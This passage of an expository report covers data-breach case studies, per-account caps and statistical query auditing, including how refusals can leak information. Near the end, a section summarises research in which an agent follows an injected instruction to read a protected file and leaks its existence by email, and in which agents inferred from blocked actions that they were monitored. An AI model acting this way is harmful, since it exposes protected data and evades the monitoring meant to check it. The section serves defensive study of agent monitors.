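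Coupang first told the authorities that the leak involved 4,536 accounts. DigitalToday reported that government investigators found more than 30 million. The official totals differ because the authorities counted different things. The science ministry's joint investigation counted 33,673,817 views of the page where members edit their details. The privacy commission excluded repeated views and members who had since closed their accounts, which left about 33.22 million members. It then added at least 4.33 million non-members whose details appeared in delivery address books, for a total of about 37.5 million people. The page views exceed the number of members by only about 1%, so the attacker seems to have opened most members' pages once.

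The difference was much larger for apartment building entry codes. The ministry reported 50,000 lookups, and Coupang (2026) objected that these concerned only 2,609 accounts, or about 19 lookups per account. Both figures can be correct, since the ministry's figure includes repeated lookups.

All these figures describe access, not egress. Financial News (2026) reported criticism that the joint investigation had not clearly determined whether the attacker transferred the data elsewhere.

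The two authorities proposed different remedies. The ministry said Coupang needed a system to detect and block passes that had not gone through the normal issuing process, according to The Star's *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026). The privacy commission fined the company 624.7 billion won, including 423.6 billion for security failures related to the leak, and ordered stronger safeguards. Its criticism of the shared threshold implies that pages with personal data need a separate, stricter one. The commission also accused Coupang of deleting about five months of app access logs after being ordered to preserve them, and of continuing to delete logs automatically after six months. Coupang says the decision did not sufficiently reflect its explanations and that it expects legal proceedings to establish the facts.

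### Estimates of what a per-account cap would have done

The following estimates combine the investigators' figures with assumptions about normal use, which the investigators did not test.

At Equifax, 265 successful searches returned data on 145.5 million people, an average of about 550,000 per search. A cap of 10,000 distinct people per account would have blocked the first query of average size. But the attackers could have made smaller queries. In the worst case, they would have used one account on each of the 51 databases, each with a separate cap of 10,000 people in any 30 days. They could then have reached each cap three times in 76 days and taken about 1.5 million records, or 1% of the actual loss. This assumes that the accounts normally looked up one consumer at a time, as a website for disputes would. If the attackers had stolen the password to an account that processed millions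 of records every night, the cap on that account would have been too high to help.

Limiting the number of queries would have achieved much less. The attackers averaged 118 queries a day, so a limit of 100 a day would have stretched the same 9,000 queries from 76 days to 90.

A cap at Marriott would probably have blocked the first export of a large guest table, no later than April 2015 and 41 months before the Guardium alert. This assumes that the compromised account had no routine reason to copy the whole table. Some accounts do, since administrators regularly back up entire databases. They would have to exempt the backup account from the cap or set its limit to the full number of records, and either choice leaves the data unprotected if an attacker controls that account.

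Whether a counting monitor would have stopped the Desjardins breach depends on where it counted. A monitor at the data warehouses would have attributed the records to the colleagues who copied them, leaving the thief's count for the confidential banking data at zero. Blocking the colleagues' transfers would have protected the data, but the department treated the monthly transfer as ordinary work, so the monitor's cap might well have allowed it.

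A monitor on the employees' computers could have counted the distinct customers whose data each person copied to USB keys. Normal use should have been close to zero, because company rules prohibited storing personal information on outside devices. With a cap of 1,000 customers in 30 days, the thief could have taken at most about 27,000 people's data in 26 months, or 0.3% of the actual loss. The monitor would have needed to identify customers in files he had compiled himself. A simple block on USB keys would have stopped this copying without identifying or counting customers, and Desjardins extended such a block to all its business lines after the breach.

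The Coupang case is the hardest for a per-account cap, because the attacker could forge passes. A customer normally needs to see only one set of account details, so a cap of ten accounts would be generous. If all the forged requests had carried the same identity, the monitor would have stopped them at the eleventh account. But if each pass named a different customer, the monitor would have recorded about 33 million customers each opening their own page, and no count would have gone above one. A per-account cap is useful here only once the company can reject forged passes, as the ministry asked it to do.

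A total for the whole page would not depend on those identities. The theft averaged about 158,000 members a day over about 210 days. If each of the 33 million members normally opened the page once a year, ordinary traffic would be about 91,000 views a day, and the theft would have nearly tripled it. The same number of extra views would add less than 0.2% to the traffic on product pages with, say, 100 million views a day. These traffic levels are invented, but they show why a threshold suited to product pages can miss a large theft of personal data. However, a page total cannot identify the thief, and blocking the page would also lock out honest customers, so the total is better suited to raising alerts than to blocking access.

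The four delays also show how much a working cap can let through. Under the hospital's cap of 1,000 patients in 30 days, a thief who used one account's full allowance could take at most:

| Delay before discovery | Breach with that delay | Patients' records taken |
|---|---|---|
| 76 days | Equifax | 3,000 |
| About 210 days | Coupang | 7,000 |
| 26 months | Desjardins | 27,000 |
| About 4 years | Marriott | 49,000 |

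The cap would have protected 94% of the hospital's 50,000 patients after 76 days, but only 2% after four years. An earlier alert would help only if someone investigated it promptly, and the reports about Coupang and the log reviews at Desjardins suggest that organisations cannot assume that someone will.

### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Regulators investigate breaches that caused serious harm, so their reports overrepresent failures of monitoring. A theft that a counter stops after 1,000 records may produce only an internal incident report. Suppose two companies each face 100 attempted thefts, and the first company's monitor stops 95 on the first day while the second's stops five. If regulators publish reports only on thefts that continued for months, there will be at most five reports about the first company and at most 95 about the second. Each report will describe a monitor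 that failed, so a reader who picked one report about each company could not tell which had the better monitor.

The published record also omits the worst failures, which are the thefts that no one has discovered. Desjardins learned of its breach from the police, and Coupang from a customer after the attacker had sent a threatening email. If those thieves had attracted less attention, the thefts might have lasted longer or stayed hidden. The published cases therefore cannot show how long undetected thefts typically last or what share of thefts organisations find.

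Measuring a detection rate requires a known number of thefts. Researchers can stage thefts in a working organisation, or insert simulated ones into records of ordinary staff activity, then count how many the monitor detects, how many days it takes and how many honest people it flags. Small trials give imprecise rates. If a monitor detected 18 of 20 staged thefts, the 95% confidence interval around its observed rate of 90% would run from about 68% to 99%. Simulated thieves may also behave more predictably than real ones, and simulated employees may have fewer of the unusual but legitimate tasks that cause false alarms.

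The result would depend heavily on how quickly the staged thieves worked. The hospital's cap would stop every test account that took 2,500 new patients' records a day and none that took 33 a day. The same cap would have a detection rate of 50% in a test with equal numbers of each and 100% in a test with only fast thieves. A useful study would therefore give the detection rate for each speed of theft, along with the number of records lost before someone stopped the theft.

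## How does a query auditor decide that the answers so far reveal too much?

Subtracting one ward total from another can reveal a single patient's bill without anyone opening a record. Other disclosures come from combining more than two totals and are harder to spot.

Suppose four people work in the hospital's payroll office. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev earn 50, 60, 70 and 80 thousand pounds a year. A researcher may ask for the total pay of a group but not for an individual salary. With x₁ to x₄ standing for the four salaries in that order, the researcher obtains three totals:

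- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 180
- x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 190
- x₃ + x₄ = 150

The groups of three are the same except that one includes Cara and the other Dev, so Dev earns 10 more than Cara. Together they earn 150, so Cara earns 70 and Dev earns 80. No two of these answers would have revealed anyone's salary.

A threshold monitor would miss this even if it counted every record that contributed to an answer. Its count would reach four after the totals for the two larger groups and would not rise when the total for Cara and Dev completed the disclosure. Labels would not help either. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton point out in *Secure Databases* that mechanisms that track the source of information keep no history of what the system has already released.

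### An auditor for sums

Early proposals for auditing had people read query logs. In *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (1982), Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed how a program could store the query history compactly and check it automatically. Their method for sums, Audit Expert, represents a user's knowledge as a matrix with one column per person, as Adam and Wortmann describe in their 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*. Each query starts as a row with a 1 for everyone in the queried group and a 0 for everyone else.

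The auditor simplifies the rows by row reduction, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations. It adds and subtracts multiples of rows until each row starts with a 1 and every other row has a 0 in that column. In outline, it handles a new query as follows:

1. Write the query as a row, and subtract multiples of the stored rows to cancel as much of it as possible.
2. If nothing is left, the answer already follows from earlier answers, so release it and store nothing.
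3. Otherwise, add what is left to a copy of the matrix and reduce the copy.
4. If any row of the copy has exactly one non-zero entry, refuse the query and discard the copy. If not, answer the query and keep the copy as the new matrix.

After the totals for the two groups of three, the reduced matrix looks like this. The last column gives the matching combination of answers.

| Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Value |
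|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 190 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −10 |

Both rows still involve at least two people. Adding the total for Cara and Dev would change the matrix to:

| Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |

Cara and Dev now each have a row to themselves, so the auditor refuses the query. Ann and Ben would still be safe, since only the sum of their values would be known.

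The test in step 4 detects every combination of the totals that isolates one person. Suppose some combination of the reduced rows isolates Dev. Each reduced row starts with a 1 in a column where all the other rows have a 0, so every row used in the combination leaves a non-zero entry in its own column. A combination with only one non-zero entry can therefore use only one row, and that row must already isolate Dev.

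The auditor's decision depends only on who is in each group, not on the value column, so it would refuse the same query if all four people earned the same. This affects whether a refusal can itself reveal information, which the next section covers.

The matrix for a database of L people also never has more than L − 1 independent rows, however many queries the user asks, as long as nobody's value can be worked out. According to Adam and Wortmann, checking a new query takes at most a number of steps proportional to L². For the hospital's 50,000 patients, that is about 2.5 billion steps, or perhaps a few seconds on a modern processor. At eight bytes an entry, a full matrix would take up 20 gigabytes per user, but the matrix for a researcher who had asked only 200 queries would take up at most 80 megabytes. Adam and Wortmann, who had the computers of 1989 in mind, considered the method suitable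 only for small databases.

Some queries take much less computation to audit. If the database lists people by age, the total for an age range is the difference between two running totals, each counted from the start of the list. A user can work out one person's value only when a chain of answers connects the running total just before that person with the one that includes them. Tracking these connections is easier than reducing a matrix. Adam and Wortmann report that for such range queries, time and storage proportional to L are enough while the user has asked fewer than L queries.

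The order of the queries affects what the hospital can release. The auditor answers the first two of the three payroll totals the researcher asks for and refuses the third, even if the third is the most useful. An auditor might instead choose which queries to answer to release as much as possible, but Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

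### A theorem behind a limit on queries

A simpler approach is to restrict the size of the groups. The hospital could answer only queries about at least K and at most L − K of the L people in its database. The upper limit stops a user from subtracting a nearly complete total from the complete one. But Adam and Wortmann report that this rule is easy to defeat even when K is close to half the database, because two large totals can still differ by one person. The rule checks each query separately, so it doesn't prevent a user from combining two allowed answers to learn that person's value.

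Dobkin, Jones and Lipton therefore studied a limit on how much the groups may overlap. In the main result of *Secure Databases*, the database holds n numbers, every query asks for the sum of exactly k of them, and no two queries may have more than r people in common. The user already knows l of the values, where 0 ≤ l < k − 1. S(n, k, r, l) is the smallest number of queries that is enough to reveal a value the user did not know. Their theorem states that

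S(n, k, r, l) ≥ 1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r.

In the proof, the user can isolate one value only by combining the totals so that all the other unknown values cancel, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query contains k values. At most l + 1 of them can appear just once, namely the l values the user already knows and the one the attack reveals. At least k − (l + 1) must therefore appear again in later queries, and each later query can repeat at most r of them.

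If each query covers 100 people, no two queries share more than one person and the user knows nothing in advance, the bound is 100 queries. A hospital that allowed each researcher 99 such queries would protect every exact value. A cap on opened records gives a weaker guarantee, since a thief can keep everything up to the limit. Here a theorem also justifies the threshold, which is rare, so the administrator doesn't have to guess what number is safe.

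In a small database, the limit on overlap is enough to protect individual values, even without a limit on the number of queries. Each new query has to include many people who were not in earlier ones, and the database runs out of them. With the same settings, no series of queries can reveal a value if the database has fewer than 5,050 people.

An attack may need more queries than the bound. For the same settings and a database of at least 9,901 people, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton construct a set of 199 queries that reveals a value, so the true minimum lies between 100 and 199. If the hospital lets queries overlap by up to five people, the bound falls from 100 queries to 21. If a user already knows 50 of the values, the bound is 50 queries even with an overlap of one.

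Adam and Wortmann conclude that for typical group sizes and overlaps, the bound is too low to hinder an attacker much. With groups of 20 that may share 10 people, it guarantees only that an attack takes at least three queries. Stricter settings rule out ordinary statistics. The hospital could not release both a total for all patients and a total for those receiving a certain treatment, because the smaller group lies within the larger one. The monitor must also compare each new query with all of the user's earlier ones. Audit Expert is less restrictive, since it allows groups of any size and overlap unless the answer would reveal one person's value.

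### Yes/no data and known ranges

The matrix test assumes that a salary could be any number. Suppose everybody knows that no one in the payroll office earns more than 80. The answer x₃ + x₄ = 150 then shows that Cara and Dev each earn between 70 and 80. The auditor would allow this query on its own, because its row contains two people and neither salary is exactly determined.

Yes/no data, which computer scientists call Boolean, cause a more serious problem because the auditor can miss exact values too. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with four variables. Let w, x, y and z be 1 if a patient has an infection and 0 if not, and suppose that a researcher learns:

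- w + x + y = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

The matrix test would allow these three answers because, if the variables could be any numbers, there would be infinitely many solutions, and no variable would have the same value in all of them. But each variable can only be 0 or 1. Patients x and y must have the same status, because each adds up to 1 with z. They cannot both be infected, since w + x + y would then be at least 2. So neither is infected, while w and z both are, and the three answers have revealed the status of all four patients.

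With yes/no data, a single answer can reveal individual values. If a query counts the infected patients in a group of two, a total of two reveals that both are infected, while a total of one doesn't reveal which patient is. The auditor therefore has to consider the actual answers, which it could ignore when the data were salaries with no upper or lower bound.

This makes the general problem much harder. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, found that the techniques for continuous data do not work for yes-or-no data, and their complexity results suggest that no general efficient solution exists. To show that a patient's status has leaked, the auditor must show that it is the same in every combination of yes and no that fits the answers. Fifty patients have about a million billion combinations before any answers rule some out. The problem is coNP-complete,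 which makes it as hard as proving that an arbitrary logic puzzle has no solution.

Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, show that the auditor's decision can be at least as hard as solving a standard logic puzzle. If the total for three patients is one, then exactly one of them is infected. A long list of such facts about overlapping groups of three forms the puzzle, and nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly.

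Jonsson and Krokhin extend the analysis to any attribute with finitely many possible values, such as a five-point scale for the severity of an illness. They work out exactly which families of queries an auditor can check efficiently. Checking any other family is coNP-complete if a widely believed conjecture holds. They also consider a stricter policy that requires the auditor to prevent a user from narrowing a value down to K or fewer possibilities. For some families of queries on the five-point scale, it's easy to check whether the answers leave a patient only one possible grade, but coNP-complete to check whether they leave at most two.

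Auditors can avoid the worst cases by restricting the queries or by refusing more often than necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for yes/no data when each query covers a range on one scale, such as patients aged 40 to 49. For ranges on two scales at once, such as age and date of admission, they prove that the problem is NP-hard.

Their other algorithm is approximate. According to Shmatikov, it is based on the condition that every patient, infected or not, has a partner with the opposite status who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their statuses would leave all the answers unchanged, so the answers cannot reveal which of them is infected. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an auditor that requires it will refuse some harmless queries.

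For numbers such as salaries, an auditor can protect a range instead of an exact value. It calculates the lowest and highest salary each person could have, given the answers so far and any known limits, and refuses a query if answering it would make that range too narrow. Earlier auditors did this by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, over the full history for each new query. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, instead store the current bounds and update them. They present this as the first practical method for auditing ranges as queries arrive. In the payroll office, a rule that every salary's range must stay at least 20 wide would block the answer of 150 for Cara and Dev, provided the auditor had been given the maximum of 80.

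### Maximum and median queries

Suppose the researcher asks for the highest salary in a group instead of the total. Among Ann, Ben and Dev it is 80, and among Ann, Ben and Cara it is 70. The second answer means that Ann and Ben earn at most 70, so Dev must be the one who earns 80.

Shmatikov presents a general test that he credits to Kleinberg and colleagues. For each person, the auditor finds the lowest maximum among the answers for groups that include that person. Here it is 70 for Ann, Ben and Cara, and 80 for Dev. A person's value has leaked exactly when some query supplies the lowest maximum for that person and for nobody else. The query that returned 80 does so only for Dev, so Dev's value has leaked. The query that returned 70 does so for three people, so it does not identify which of them earns 70.

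Unlike an auditor for sums, an auditor for maximums must consider the answers as well as who is in each group. If Ann had earned 70 and had been the highest earner in both groups, both answers would have been 70 and neither would have singled anyone out.

Medians can also reveal an individual's value. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton proved that if every query returns the median of k people with different values, where k is odd, at most 1.5 × (k + 1) + 2 queries are needed to determine someone's value in any database of at least k + 2 people. For groups of 99, the maximum is 152 queries.

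### Checking before or after the answers

The auditors described so far can work online or offline. An online auditor is an in-loop monitor. An offline auditor examines a log of past queries and answers to determine whether they revealed something. If the payroll totals had already gone out, the hospital could still use an offline auditor to find out that it should notify Cara and Dev but not Ann and Ben.

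Offline auditing can take less computation because the auditor has the whole set of queries. Chin and Ozsoyoglu found a way to check a set of queries more efficiently than one at a time. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* compares Audit Expert's original mode, which checks queries as they arrive, with a static mode. The static mode needs much less time and storage, so it is also suitable for large databases. An organisation that publishes the same tables every year could use this approach because it knows the queries in advance. It would not suit a researcher who chooses each query based on the last answer.

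An online auditor's refusals may also reveal something to the user, a problem that an offline auditor avoids.

### How often does an auditor refuse?

An auditor that refuses most queries is of little use, however secure it is. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor for sums can keep answering with few refusals when the database is large. They also developed efficient online auditors for maximums, and for mixtures of maximums and minimums.

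The result makes sense because, with 50,000 patients, a few hundred totals for large, unrelated groups leave far more unknowns than equations, and a combination of those totals is unlikely to cancel out every patient but one. In an office of four people, three totals are enough to isolate someone.

How soon the auditor starts refusing queries depends heavily on what users ask. If someone requests the total for a ward and then the total for the same ward without one patient, the auditor has to refuse the second query, however large the database is. Analysts who break the same population down by age, department and diagnosis may also meet refusals sooner than those who ask about unrelated groups. If the data never change, the auditor can give only a limited number of new answers. Once the matrix has L − 1 independent rows, it must refuse every query whose answer doesn't already follow from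 earlier ones.

### Outside knowledge

An auditor accounts only for the knowledge recorded in its matrix. Suppose Ann earns 50. If she learns that she and Ben earn 110 together, she can work out that Ben earns 60. The auditor can prevent this by including a row for Ann's salary in the matrix it keeps for her from the start, and testing only whether her answers reveal other people's salaries. It cannot do the same for a salary that Ann learned in conversation.

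*Secure Databases* has a similar example, in which a database of nine political donors releases only group totals. Donors in the sugar industry gave $120,000 and donors in the north-east gave $90,000. Each group has three donors, two of whom belong to both. Someone who knows that the third north-eastern donor gave $60,000 can calculate that the third sugar donor gave $90,000. Even without prior knowledge, someone can calculate all nine donations from the twelve totals in the example.

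Adam and Wortmann rate Audit Expert's robustness to outside knowledge as low, because it will release totals for very small groups. They also say it may be more cautious than necessary, because a user must know exactly who is in each group to combine totals. A researcher who asks for the total pay of all staff over 50 may not know who they are. Adam and Wortmann consider such detailed knowledge rare in practice, but a colleague in the payroll office would have it.

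*Epistemic Privacy*, a later paper, makes the assumptions about prior knowledge explicit. It describes an offline auditor that takes as input a description of what users might already believe. A sensitive fact counts as private if no user with such beliefs could become more confident of it by learning the answer. This definition covers partial leaks, which a test for exact values misses. The verdict can still be wrong if the assumptions are wrong, and an administrator has no direct way to check what users believe.

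### Colluding users

Suppose three researchers each ask for a different one of the payroll totals. If the auditor keeps a separate matrix for each researcher, every matrix has a single row covering at least two people, so the auditor answers all three queries. When the researchers combine their answers, they learn what Cara and Dev earn. One person with three accounts could do the same. The overlap theorem has the same limit because it bounds the total number of queries needed, not the number per account.

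The hospital can solve this by keeping a single matrix for everyone. Any number of accounts acting together then cannot work out an exact salary, as long as the test's other assumptions hold. But the auditor now treats all users as though they shared every answer, so a researcher who had never used the database could be refused because of queries that strangers asked years earlier. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could feasibly account for collusion, and this was one of their reasons for questioning its practical use.

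A matrix for each research group would be a compromise. It would protect against collusion within a group but not between groups, so it is appropriate only if the hospital has some reason to think the groups don't exchange results.

### Changing data

The payroll office earns 260 in total. If Dev leaves, the total falls to 180, and the difference of 80 is his salary. To detect this, the auditor must keep Dev's column in the matrix after the hospital has deleted his record. It would then refuse to give the new total, even though a manager might reasonably want it.

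A pay rise is more complicated. If Dev's salary goes up from 80 to 85, the auditor needs a separate column for the new salary, because otherwise the old and new totals would contradict each other. The difference between the totals involves two unknowns, Dev's old and new salaries, so the auditor allows both answers. Anyone who knows that only Dev got a rise can still work out that it was 5. If rises are confidential, the hospital has to configure the auditor to protect the difference between a person's old and new salaries as well as the salaries.

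Adam and Wortmann warn that a user who knows about additions, deletions and changes has many new ways to attack almost any method that restricts queries. For databases that divide people into fixed groups, they discuss a proposal to delay additions and deletions until at least two affect the same group. But users then get out-of-date totals, which defeats the purpose of a live database.

### Ordinary database queries

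Most database queries do more than compute a sum or a maximum. An SQL query can join several tables, filter the rows and return individual values along with totals. Simple auditors are hard to apply to such queries because each handles only one type of answer. An auditor that tracked sums and maximums separately would also miss what they reveal together. If Ann and Dev's salaries total 130 and the higher salary is 80, one of them earns 80 and the other 50, though neither answer alone gives both figures.

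*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* presents an auditor that handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations and avoids leaking information through its refusals. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) instead have the administrator define a forbidden view, such as the link between patients' names and their diagnoses. The auditor then decides whether a batch of queries is suspicious with respect to that view.

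The difficulty of this decision depends on how strictly the administrator defines "suspicious". Motwani and colleagues compare several definitions that differ in what they can detect and how hard they are to check. One of them allows efficient auditing of a large class of conjunctive queries, which look up rows that meet several conditions at once, possibly across several tables. The auditor can work offline on a log or online as queries arrive. It could cover many of the hospital's routine searches, but not every query that SQL allows.

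## Can a refusal reveal what it protects?

Suppose three clerks in the payroll office received bonuses. A researcher asks for the total, and the auditor answers 15 thousand pounds. The researcher then asks for the largest bonus, and the auditor refuses. From the refusal, the researcher can infer that each clerk received exactly 5 thousand pounds.

The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 must be at least 5. If it were 8, the auditor could safely release that answer, because the researcher would not know which clerk received the 8 or how the other two shared the remaining 7. Only an answer of 5 would reveal anyone's bonus, since all three would then have to be equal. An auditor that refuses only dangerous answers therefore refuses only when the answer is 5, so its refusal reveals as much as the answer would. Shmatikov credits the example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim.

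In another of Nissim's examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any value to within 1. A user asks for a + b, and the auditor refuses. It refuses only if the total is at most 1, which puts both values between 0 and 1, or at least 199, which puts both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for b + c. The auditor answers 50, because that total alone shows only that b and c are each between 0 and 50. But b can't be 99 or more if b + c is 50, so the user learns that a and b are between 0 and 1, and c is between 49 and 50.

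That refusal reveals so much because only about one pair in 10,000 would cause it if the values are spread evenly over the scale. The leak also grew because the auditor checked b + c against its earlier answers but not its earlier refusal.

### Refusals that the user could have predicted

In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) pointed out that a method for checking a finished log cannot simply be used to screen queries to a live database, because its refusals may leak information. They proposed, there and in the journal version, *Denials leak information* (2013), to make every refusal predictable. An auditor is simulatable if a program without access to the database could make the same decisions using only the past queries, their answers and the new query.

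Let C be the set of all databases that fit the answers so far. The user knows only that the real database is in C. If the auditor's decision depends on hidden values, a refusal rules out every database in C for which the auditor would have answered. In the bonus example, C contains every set of three numbers that add up to 15, and the refusal cuts it down to one. A simulatable auditor bases its decision only on the queries and past answers, which are the same for every database in C, so its refusal rules out none of them.

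A strict simulatable auditor checks every database in C and refuses a query if the answer would expose someone in any of them. After releasing the total of 15, it would always refuse to give the largest bonus, because the three bonuses might all be 5. It would refuse the researcher even if the bonuses were really 2, 5 and 8, when the answer would be harmless.

Audit Expert, the matrix method for sums, is already simulatable because it uses only the membership of each group. An auditor for maximums isn't simulatable if it uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse. Suppose everyone knows that nobody in the payroll office earns more than 80 and that the maximum for Ann, Ben and Dev is 80. A maximum below 80 for Ann, Ben and Cara would then expose Dev's salary, while a maximum of 80 would expose nobody's. An auditor that refuses only in the first case reveals Dev's salary by refusing.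 Kenthapadi and colleagues show that simulatable auditing of maximums is possible, but in this example the auditor would have to refuse in both cases.

Simulatable auditors refuse many more queries when values have known limits. On the scale from 0 to 100, the total for any group could be close to zero, which would reveal that every value in the group is also close to zero. A strict simulatable auditor would therefore refuse every total, however large the group. It would also refuse every count of infected patients, because the count might equal the size of the group.

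A looser rule is to refuse only if the answer would expose someone in more than, say, 1% of the databases in C. The user can do the same calculation, so the refusals still reveal nothing. The auditor would now answer a + b, but for one pair in 10,000 that answer would expose someone. The calculation also requires an assumption about how common different values are, which may be wrong.

### Random refusals and remembered refusals

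An auditor can't reliably hide its meaningful refusals among random ones. Suppose it refuses all dangerous queries and a random 1% of harmless ones, and that before the user asks for a + b, the chance that the answer is dangerous is 0.01%. A refusal raises that chance to about 1%. If the auditor makes a new random choice each time, three refusals of the same query raise it to 99%. Storing the first decision would prevent this further increase, but only if the auditor recognised every other query that amounts to the same question.

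Refusing more harmless queries at random makes each refusal less revealing. If the auditor refused half of all harmless queries, one refusal would only double the chance that the query was dangerous, to 0.02%. But a refusal stops being a clue only when the auditor refuses harmless queries as often as dangerous ones. Since it must always refuse the dangerous ones, it would have to refuse every harmless query that the user cannot tell apart from them, as a strict simulatable auditor does.

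*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an alternative auditor that works out everything a user could infer from each refusal. The auditor adds this to what the user knows from earlier answers and refusals. It then checks each new query against the combined knowledge by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, which computers can usually solve efficiently. In the example with values from 0 to 100, it would record that a and b are at the same end of the scale, and would then refuse to give b + c.

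Lu and three co-authors claim that this auditor removes the threat from refusals. It may also answer more queries than a strict simulatable auditor, since it can still use the true answer when deciding whether to refuse. However, recording a refusal does not undo what it has already revealed. In the bonus example, the refusal alone reveals all three bonuses, as would the answer, so restricting later queries cannot help. To prevent that breach, an auditor has to check what a later refusal might reveal before it releases the total, or refuse the maximum whatever the bonuses are.

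### Refusals by a threshold monitor

When a request names the patients, a threshold monitor's refusals are usually harmless. A user who knows the cap and has tracked which patients' records the account has already opened can predict every decision, so a refusal reveals nothing about anyone's record. A user who doesn't know the cap may learn it from refusals, but the cap is not patient data.

This assumes that the user knows what is in S, which is not true if several clerks share an account. Once a shared account reaches its cap, the monitor allows it to open only records it has opened before. A clerk who requests a patient's record can then tell from the monitor's decision whether a colleague has opened it in the last 30 days. If one has, that may suggest the patient was recently in hospital.

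Searches cause a more serious leak because the user does not know in advance which patients match. Suppose an account stands at 990 and a clerk searches for everyone in a certain village with a certain diagnosis. The monitor refuses if more than 10 new patients match, so the clerk learns from a refusal that there are at least 11. Once the account is at the cap, the monitor refuses any search that matches a new patient but returns an empty list if nobody matches. A refusal can therefore confirm a person's diagnosis when the search describes only that person. The monitor's count does not limit this leak, because a refused request adds nothing to S.

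DataLawyer has the same weakness when it enforces a cap like this one, because it decides after checking the rows that contributed to the answer. Explaining a refusal can leak more, because the evidence shown to a blocked user might include facts about the hidden records.

The hospital can prevent the leak by deciding whether to allow a search before running it. If a search can return at most 20 patients, the monitor would require 20 free places under the cap, however many patients match. It would then add to S only the patients who appear in the results, so the user would still know what S contains. Requiring 20 places would again cause some unnecessary refusals. For example, an account at 985 could no longer run a search that would have found two patients.

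### Refusals and software agents

A software agent can pass on what it learns from a refusal. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) describes an agent that follows an injected instruction to read a protected file. The enforcement layer refuses, but if its message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can mention this in an email. Chinaei argues that flow control would miss the leak because the refused call returned no data to label. Chinaei cites a study by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio as evidence that agents learn from refusals. In that study, agents inferred from blocked actions alone that they were being monitored.

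Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), checks every call between an agent and its tools. It builds a graph of the session that contains the tool calls, the data they returned, the fields within that data, and the refused calls. Links show which call produced which data and which later calls used it. Each piece of data has a trust level, and a call inherits the lowest trust level of all the data that led to it.

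When ARM refuses a call, it adds a "counterfactual" link from that call to the agent's next one, to record that the agent might have acted differently without the refusal. ARM blocks the next call because of this link. It cannot observe the model's reasoning, so it has to assume that the next call may depend on the refusal.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. The first was the protected-file example. In the second, text from an untrusted email passed through a formatting tool before the agent sent it on. In the third, a contact record combined a trusted name with an untrusted email address. The comparison system differed only in its test of where data came from, which just checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session. ARM blocked all three attacks and the comparison system blocked none. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond, while a call to a language model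 typically takes at least 100 milliseconds.

These results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would work. Chinaei designed each attack so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, and the tests involved no language model. The comparison system was deliberately simple, so the results do not show that ARM outperforms existing flow-control systems. Chinaei also did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate calls.

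The protected-file test has another weakness. ARM refused the request because the file's path matched a list of sensitive locations. It did so before the request reached the file system, so it would have refused even if the file had not existed. The agent's later claim that the file existed was therefore only a guess. The test shows that ARM can block a message that follows a refusal, but not that this refusal leaked anything about the file. The refusal could still have revealed the rule behind it to an agent that did not know it, and Chinaei warns that a series of refusals may show an attacker which resources an organisation protects.

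Linking each refusal to the next call also causes both false alarms and missed leaks. If the help desk's agent requests a record it isn't allowed to open, ARM could block a legitimate next request. Chinaei says ARM can miss a leak if the information passes through several actions before leaving. The published algorithm is also unclear about how a chain of refusals ends. It records every blocked call as a new refusal and links the following call to it, so a literal implementation could block everything the agent tried for the rest of the session.

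It would often be simpler to remove the clue. If the hospital's system gives the same reply, after the same delay, for a protected record as for one that does not exist, the agent learns nothing about the record that it could pass on.

### When a privacy budget runs out

Some databases add random noise to statistical answers and count each query against a privacy budget, a cap on how much all the answers together may reveal about any one person. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011), in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, point out that someone using such a system over a network can observe the answer, the time it takes to arrive, and whether the system refuses the query for lack of budget, so a privacy guarantee has to cover all three. They argue that even a one-bit leak is too much if it answers a sensitive question about a named person.

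Refusing queries when a budget runs out can leak information if the system works out how much of the budget a query uses while running it on the private data. That amount may depend on whether a particular person's record is present, so the remaining budget, or the fact that it has run out, can reveal whether the record is there. Haeberlen and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a version of PINQ, a research prototype whose download page warned that it was not secure enough for real use.

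Another system, Airavat, avoids this problem by deducting from the privacy budget before the query runs. However, it could reject a whole query because of what the query's code did while processing a single record, and the user could see the rejection. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend stopping only the work on that record, using a preset default value as its result, and letting the rest of the query finish.

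The Fuzz system analyses the text of each query to determine how much of the privacy budget it will use, before touching the data. It rejects any query that it cannot guarantee to complete within the remaining budget. The amount used does not depend on what the database contains, so neither does the point at which the budget runs out. A refusal therefore reveals nothing about the people in the database, although if several users share the budget, it may show one of them that the others have been asking questions.

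This remedy also restricts users, who must write their queries in a language that Fuzz can analyse. The analysis gives only an upper limit on how much one person's data could affect the result, so Fuzz may deduct more than necessary from the budget and use it up early.

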